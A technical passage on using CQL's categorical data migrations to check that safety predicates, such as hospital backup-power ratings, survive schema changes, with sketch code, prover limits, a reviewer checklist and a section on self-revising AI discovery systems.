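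Errors can also accumulate when the coarser model predicts several steps ahead. Suppose it commutes with the real system only to within 2 degrees per step, and each of its steps multiplies the difference between two temperatures by at most L. A prediction that is off by e before a step is then off by at most L × e + 2 afterwards. If the first reading is exact, the safe threshold for a prediction changes as follows.

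| L | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 78 | 76.125 | 76 |
| 1 | 78 | 70 | None |
| 2 | 78 | 18 | None |

A monitor that takes a fresh reading at each step can keep using 78. The growing margins apply to a controller that relies on the model's forecast.

Capucci and Myers have a numerical version of their certificates that includes a margin. It uses Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from its resting point and decrease over time unless the inputs push the system away. The certificates are inequalities with a slack term. The slacks add up when systems are connected, and too much slack invalidates the proof of stability. The slack loosens only the inequality, and the map must still commute exactly with the dynamics.

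The post with the urn requires only that the steps commute approximately, and says that a proper definition would need something like a distance between model states and a probability distribution over the states of the world. The temperature margin uses a distance. *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) uses probabilities. Its models consist of a set of features and a probability distribution over possible worlds, and a morphism is a relation r between the worlds of one model and those of another. An imperfect morphism doesn't have to match the probabilities, as long as every world with nonzero probability is related to a world with nonzero probability in the other model. The ideal gas laws and a model of bouncing atoms are related in this way, since the gas laws only approximate what the atoms do.

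Armstrong proves that such a pair always has an underlying model, a distribution over linked pairs of worlds whose marginals are as close as possible to the original distributions. He proposes the smallest total mismatch, L(r) (unrelated to the factor L above), as a measure of how severe a change of ontology is. The mismatch can be assigned wholly to one model, treating the other as correct, or split between them.

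L(r) does give a margin for predicates about probability. Suppose the old model is correct, A is the set of unsafe old worlds, and B contains every new world that r links to a world in A. Then the probability of A in the old model is at most the probability of B in the new one plus L(r)/2. The margin is half of L(r) because two distributions with a total mismatch of L(r) differ by at most L(r)/2 on any one event. For example, suppose both models have just two worlds, "power" and "blackout", and the blackout probability is 0.01 in the old model and 0.001 in the new one. The mismatch is 0.009 for each world, so L(r) is 0.018. A limit of 0.02 on the blackout probability must then become 0.02 − 0.009 = 0.011 in the new model.

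But L(r) doesn't bound the error in any single state, so it can't replace the 2 degrees. Armstrong notes that L(r) may be low because the situations in which the two models disagree are unlikely. In this example, the two models differ by a factor of ten on the chance of a blackout, yet L(r) is only 0.018 out of a possible 2.

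## Running a migration in CQL and checking the result

A short program in CQL, the open-source tool that implements the three functors, can test the hospital's predicate. The listings below are untested sketches that adapt the syntax of Categorical Databases' *Tutorial*.

### A program for the hospital

A CQL file begins with the typeside, which here declares types for whole numbers and true-or-false values, and the function atLeast. CQL runs the code in quotation marks to read a constant or compute a function.

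```
typeside Ty = literal {
	java_types
		Integer = "java.lang.Integer"
		Boolean = "java.lang.Boolean"
	java_constants
		Integer = "return java.lang.Integer.parseInt(input[0])"
		Boolean = "return java.lang.Boolean.parseBoolean(input[0])"
	java_functions
		atLeast : Integer, Integer -> Boolean = "return input[0] >= input[1]"
}
```

The old schema includes the adequate column from the earlier discussion of where to put the predicate, so the predicate is "adequate is true for every ward". The new schema's two rating columns have different names to distinguish them.

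```
schema Old = literal : Ty {
	entities
		Ward Supply
	foreign_keys
		fedBy : Ward -> Supply
	attributes
		rating : Supply -> Integer
		adequate : Ward -> Boolean
	observation_equations
		forall w. adequate(w) = atLeast(rating(fedBy(w)), 5)
	options
		program_allow_nontermination_unsafe = true
}
schema New = literal : Ty {
	entities
		Ward Mains Backup
	foreign_keys
		mainFeed : Ward -> Mains
		backupFeed : Ward -> Backup
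	attributes
		mainRating : Mains -> Integer
		backupRating : Backup -> Integer
}
```

The option in the old schema comes from the tutorial, which sets it for an equation of the same shape. One of the tool's provers turns equations into rules that shorten expressions, but replacing adequate(w) by its definition lengthens the expression, and rules that do this can run forever. This one can't, because the definition doesn't mention adequate, but the engineer has to check that because the option turns off the safeguard.

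The mapping sends Supply to Backup, the interpretation that applies during a power cut. The last two statements enter the hospital's data and apply Δ.

```
mapping ToBackup = literal : Old -> New {
	entity
		Ward -> Ward
	foreign_keys
		fedBy -> backupFeed
	attributes
		adequate -> lambda w. atLeast(backupRating(backupFeed(w)), 5)
	entity
		Supply -> Backup
	attributes
		rating -> lambda s. backupRating(s)
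}
instance Hospital = literal : New {
	generators
		w1 w2 : Ward
		m1 : Mains
		b1 b2 : Backup
	equations
		mainFeed(w1) = m1      mainFeed(w2) = m1
		backupFeed(w1) = b1    backupFeed(w2) = b2
		mainRating(m1) = 50
		backupRating(b1) = 10  backupRating(b2) = 3
}
instance OldView = delta ToBackup Hospital
```

The instance OldView should contain these rows:

| Ward | fedBy | Rating of that supply | adequate |
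|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | b1 | 10 | true |
| w2 | b2 | 3 | false |

CQL numbers the rows itself, in an order that can change between runs, so the real output won't contain the names w1 and w2. A reviewer needs a text column with the wards' names to find the failing ward.

A query can then collect the wards that pass.

```
schema Report = literal : Ty {
	entities
		Pass
	attributes
		found : Pass -> Integer
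}
query Passing = literal : Old -> Report {
	entity Pass -> {
		from
			w : Ward
		where
			adequate(w) = true
		attributes
			found -> rating(fedBy(w))
	}
}
instance Result = eval Passing OldView
```

Pass has one row and Ward has two, so the hospital fails the predicate. The query lists passing wards instead of violations so that a ward with an unknown rating counts as a failure.

The tutorial has no example of Π, but Schultz and Wisnesky show how to write any Π as a query. They consider such a query undesirable in practice if the new schema has a data column that the old data don't supply.

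### What the prover checks

Before CQL moves any data, its theorem prover checks that the mapping respects the old schema's equations. The hospital has one, and its translation has the same expression on both sides:

atLeast(backupRating(backupFeed(w)), 5) = atLeast(backupRating(backupFeed(w)), 5)

If an engineer had mapped adequate to a test of the mains rating but left fedBy mapped to the backup, the two sides would differ and the check would fail.

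The prover mostly works by rewriting. Schultz and Wisnesky describe Knuth–Bendix completion, a procedure that tries to turn a set of equations into one-way rules such that two expressions are equal exactly when the rules reduce them to the same final form. Suppose that s.upstream.upstream = s.upstream for every supply s. The resulting rule replaces two upstream steps with one, so s.upstream.upstream.upstream reduces to s.upstream, and the two are provably equal. The expressions s and s.upstream are already in final form and differ, so they aren't provably equal.

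This method settles every question if completion succeeds, but completion can't always succeed, because equations can encode any computation. When it fails, the search for a proof may run forever, so a reviewer should treat a timeout as neither a proof nor a refutation.

Engineers can also prove the conditions themselves. *Consensus-Free Spreadsheet Integration* (2022) describes spreadsheet schemas that share an overlap schema, with a mapping from the overlap to each source. CQL generated the conditions for these mappings, and one of the paper's authors proved them all in Coq, a proof assistant, in about four hours, without expert knowledge of the subject. CQL can also export the conditions in a standard format for other automated provers.

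The same paper points out that a check on one particular model always finishes but guarantees less. For example, the mistaken mapping above tests the mains rating while fedBy leads to the backup. For w2, one side of the translated equation is true (50 is at least 5) and the other is false (3 is not), so the check on the hospital's data catches the error. If b2 were rated 6, the data would satisfy the equation, and the mistake would go unnoticed until data from another hospital or a replacement generator violated it.

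Consistency needs a separate check, because data that contradict an equation make false = true provable. Schultz and Wisnesky's test replaces each placeholder with a value that the data equate with it, then checks whether the typeside alone can prove the remaining equations. The mapping that sent both Mains and Backup to Supply leaves an equation such as 50 = 10, so the test fails.

An instance that passes the test can't equate two values that the typeside keeps distinct, but a harmless instance can also fail. In one example, the only added fact is infinity + 1 = undef + 1, where infinity and undef are placeholders for unknown numbers. This equation causes no contradiction, but the instance fails because neither side is a placeholder by itself.

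These checks don't test whether atLeast does what its name says. If the engineer had typed input[1] >= input[0], the comparison would be reversed, so a backup rated 3 would pass and one rated 10 would fail. The mapping would still be valid, because the wrong function appears on both sides of the translated equation. Schultz and Wisnesky call the link to Java code experimental and say they had not fully worked out its mathematics. An engineer can instead define functions by equations, or test each function on values at and around the limit, here 4, 5 and 6.

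The project's website, Categorical Databases, claims that the prover "guarantees the correctness of CQL programs", for example that no program can produce an instance that violates a data integrity constraint. The guarantee covers only the equations somebody wrote down, and a mapping to Mains can satisfy those just as well.

### How CQL computes Σ, and how fast

Δ is easy to compute because it copies tables. Σ is harder because computing it means determining which rows exist and which are equal. In *Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase*, Meyers, Spivak and Wisnesky compute Σ in rounds. Each round adds one layer of placeholders for missing cells, collects the equalities that the old data and the new schema's equations imply, and then merges equal rows.

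The example has five faculty members, four students and two teaching assistants. Each teaching assistant is both a faculty member and a student. The new schema adds a Person table and requires each teaching assistant to count as one person.

| Stage | Rows in Person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | The old tables are in place |
| After round 1 | 9 | Each faculty member and each student got a placeholder person |
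| After round 2 | 7 | The two assistants' pairs of placeholders merged |

The expected count, 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, is a check on the output. Meyers and colleagues prove that the method finds the answer whenever it is finite. The chain of upstream supplies is endless, so the method adds a layer in every round and never stops.

The researchers tested the method on random versions of this example, with up to 12 million rows, on a 2018 MacBook Air with 16 GB of memory. It was about ten times as fast as the next-fastest algorithm they knew of. They also ran two earlier methods based on theorem proving. They attribute the gain to working on whole tables at once instead of row by row. As the input grew, the number of rows processed per second fell and the number of rows per megabyte rose. They acknowledge that random data may not resemble real data, but consider the method fast enough for multi-gigabyte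 work.

Schultz and Wisnesky found that checking mappings and queries took negligible time in the 2017 version of the tool, and they concentrated on how efficiently it built tables. They warned that their implementation was naive and that practical speeds might require generating SQL for Δ and Π and using a chase for Σ.

In July 2026, Categorical Databases described open-source CQL as "production-ready" for data that fit in one computer's memory. CQL doesn't store or update data, so engineers have to run it alongside an ordinary database. Conexus AI sells a commercial version. The chase paper is the subject of a US patent granted in February 2022. Its three authors all worked at Conexus, so the main evidence about speed comes from the developers' own tests.

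### Applications, and whether they carried constraints

The manufacturing work began with the supply-chain example that Wisnesky used to present FQL. In *Categorical Data Integration for Computational Science*, Brown, Spivak and Wisnesky (2019) report that people had since used algebraic databases to integrate data such as manufacturing service databases, financial data and health records. Their own example is from materials science, where researchers simulate the electronic properties of materials and store the results in incompatible databases.

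Brown and colleagues moved data from the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) into the schema of another database, Catalysis, and also merged the two databases into a new schema. Several of the changes in the hospital example also came up in their work, under different names.

| Difference | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated constant | Every OQMD calculation used the same software, so OQMD has no column for it | Declare the constant in the migration |
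| Columns split off into a table | Catalysis has a table of crystal cells, while OQMD lists the cell in each structure's row | Map the OQMD columns to paths |
| Several values packed into one cell | OQMD keeps a calculation's settings in one text field | Write a function that unpacks them |
| Missing detail | The source database never recorded what the new one needs | Leave a labelled null |

The most instructive difference was between two tables with the same name. Both databases have a table of structures, but an OQMD structure has an energy, which belongs to a particular calculation, while a Catalysis structure is only a geometry, which many calculations can share. CQL reports an error if someone tries to equate the tables without first removing the OQMD columns that depend on a calculation. The mismatch resembles the one over the hospital's "supply", except that here the extra columns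 allowed the software to detect it.

In an example on chemical reactions, the schema includes constraints requiring that reversing a reaction twice give the original reaction and that a simulation's rate-determining step belong to that simulation. Before any data is moved, the prover rejects mappings that would break these rules. Brown and colleagues note that no system protects against misunderstanding the domain itself. The paper is a demonstration and doesn't compare error rates with those of hand-written scripts. Spivak and Wisnesky declared that they were consulting members of Categorical Informatics, which offered CQL consulting.

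*Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (2020) argues that companies should guarantee integrity while they transform data, so that nobody has to validate the data again for each use, and it presents CQL as the means. It contrasts this with collecting raw data and cleaning them later, which it says, citing an earlier author, can take up 80% of data scientists' time. Categorical Databases lists the paper among the project's own publications. The argument fits constraints that a schema can state, but for a safety predicate, someone must also decide which old meaning the new data should satisfy.

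Of these applications, the spreadsheet work comes closest to carrying constraints, because every equation in the overlap had to follow from the equations of each source. The materials work moved data and used constraints to block bad mappings. Neither translated a predicate that separates safe states from unsafe ones.

### A system that revises its own schema

Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, apply Σ to AI systems that change their own scientific vocabulary. A schema lists the types of result the system can hold, such as contact graphs and fitted formulas, and an instance holds the actual results. When the schema changes, Σ transports the old results into the new one. The authors also require an injective homomorphism from the old state I into Δ of the new state J, so that no old result disappears or merges with another. By the correspondence that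 defines Σ, it gives a comparison map from Σ(I) to J. For each new table t, the remainder is

R(t) = the rows of J(t) that are not in the image of Σ(I)(t).

Where Σ leaves t empty, the remainder is everything in t.

They tested the idea on a system that models how flexible the parts of a protein are. One component picks proteins that the current formula should handle badly, and another proposes changes to the formula. The system accepts a change only if it reduces the total number of bits needed to write down the formula and its errors on all the data so far. It accepted 25 of 388 proposals. Over three revisions of the formula, the data grew from 122 to 1,171 observations, and the revisions saved 9.0, 37.3 and 54.3 bits. R² was 0.48 at the start and 0.41 at the end, which they attribute to harder proteins. They built the schemas and applied Σ only after the run, as an audit, so Σ played no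 part in choosing the revisions.

The remainder can miss new information, as the hospital example shows. If the old state has two wards on a supply m1 and the mapping sends Supply to Mains, Σ gives each ward a placeholder backup, and the comparison map sends these placeholders to b1 and b2. The remainder of the Backup table is then empty, although the old data didn't include the rating of 3 that makes w2 unsafe. A spare backup that feeds no ward would be in the remainder. A reviewer should therefore look for placeholders that the comparison map sends to real values, as well as for new rows.

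Wang and Buehler also require that anything that passed the old acceptance test still passes after transport. This is part of their definition of a valid revision, so someone has to check it for each revision. They prove that two valid revisions in a row form one valid revision, provided that the test still passes whenever a preservation map selects part of an accepted state. The test "every supply is rated at least 5" meets this condition, but "there is a mains unit and a backup" doesn't, because the selected part might leave out the backup.

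*Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) objects that the acceptance score uses the same evidence that the revised system was fitted on, with no independent predictor held outside the loop. It adds that the remainder measures what a revision needs, not what the old vocabulary was unable to do. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that a record of where a claim came from doesn't establish how strong the claim may be. Both objections apply to safety predicates, because a migration can have a tidy record even if its mapping is wrong.

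*Algebraic World Model* (2026) adds a test that reviewers can use. Its system restructures a learned world model with limits and colimits, the constructions behind Π and Σ. Each change must come with a statement that the proof assistant Lean accepts, and must leave the model's verdicts on recorded transitions unchanged. Checking those verdicts protects only distinctions that appear in the records. If a hospital's records include no power cut, a revision that confuses mains units with backups could pass.

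### A checklist for the reviewer

These checks assume that someone has already read the renamed predicate and agreed with its meaning.

| Check | What to do | Failure in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Look for two different constants that the result makes equal, before testing the predicate | Σ along the mapping that reverses the split gives 50 = 10 |
| Rows dropped | Count each table before and after, and name the missing rows | Π along the same mapping returns no wards, and the predicate passes |
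| Rows merged | Compare the count with the sum over the old tables minus the known overlaps | Three units become one supply |
| Unit | After Σ, look for two source rows with the same image, and for rows that come from no source row | Two wards that share a supply become one ward |
| Counit | After Δ, migrate back with Σ and compare the result with the original | Two placeholder mains units stand for the single m1 |
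| Fibres | Search for a safe and an unsafe old state that go to the same new state | Cable loads (4, 5) and (9, 0) have the same total |
| New states with no old counterpart | List new states that no old state produces, and don't accept a predicate that holds only because a table is empty | A total load of 25 |
| Recorded states | Run the old and new predicates on stored cases, including accidents | A unit rated 3 passes after a change of units |
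| Order of migrations | Run two steps separately and as one step, and compare | The last example below |

The counit check shows what the translated predicate can't depend on. Δ along ToBackup drops the mains units. Σ then gives each ward its own placeholder mains unit, and the counit sends both placeholders to m1. So no predicate translated along this mapping can require that w1 and w2 have separate mains units. A reviewer who cares about that needs another mapping or a new predicate. Schultz and Wisnesky give formulas for computing the unit and counit of any CQL query, so a program can produce these comparisons.

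Row counts can also miss errors that cancel out. If a migration loses one ward and lists another twice, the total is still correct, but comparing the lists of ward names reveals both errors.

### When the order of migrations matters

Two migrations in a row with the same functor agree with one along the combined mapping, unless someone edits the data between the steps. For example, if a team replaces unknown ratings with 0 after the first step, a ward that the combined migration leaves undecided fails instead.

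Revisions that mix Δ and Σ are harder to combine. Two successive revisions that each go through an intermediate schema apply Δ, Σ, Δ, Σ. To replace them with one revision of the same form, the engineers must swap the middle two steps to get Δ, Δ, Σ, Σ, and then combine the two Δ steps into one and the two Σ steps into one.

The Beck–Chevalley condition describes when this swap is harmless. It concerns a square of four mappings. Suppose f maps the old schema to the new one, and a reviewer wants to inspect only part of the new schema.

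- g includes that part in the new schema.
- p includes in the old schema the tables that f sends to that part.
- q sends those old tables to the part.

Going along p and then f leads to the same tables as going along q and then g. For every old state I, there is a standard homomorphism between the results of the two orders:

Σ_q(Δ_p(I)) → Δ_g(Σ_f(I))

The left side extracts the relevant old tables and then migrates them, while the right side migrates everything and then extracts the relevant tables. The condition holds if this homomorphism is always an isomorphism, so that both orders give the same tables up to row names. The two squares below omit the data columns.

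| | Supplies and ambulances | Wards and backups |
|---|---|---|
| Old schema | Mains, Backup, Ambulance | Ward |
| New schema | Supply, Vehicle | Ward and Backup, with the column backupFeed |
| Part to inspect | Supply | Backup |
| Old tables sent to that part | Mains, Backup | None |
| Old data | 1 mains unit, 2 backups, 4 ambulances | 2 wards |
| Migrate, then cut | 3 supplies | 2 placeholder backups |
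| Cut, then migrate | 3 supplies | 0 backups |

For wards and backups, the mappings commute because p and q start from an empty schema, but the migrations don't. Cutting first removes the wards, so no backups are created, since they exist only because each ward must have one. If the new Backup table has a rating column, the predicate "every backup is rated at least 5" is undecided when the reviewer migrates first, because both ratings are null, but passes when the reviewer cuts first, because there are no backups to test.

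The two orders always agree if p includes every old table and column that f sends to the inspected part, and f is a discrete opfibration, so that Σ only takes unions of tables. Each new table then contains exactly the rows of the old tables that f sends to it, and the cut removes none of them. Spivak and Wisnesky restricted Σ in their queries for the same reason.

When Σ has to create new rows, the cut must also keep every table that has a path to the inspected part. In the ward example, this means inspecting Ward together with Backup, which gives two placeholder backups in either order.
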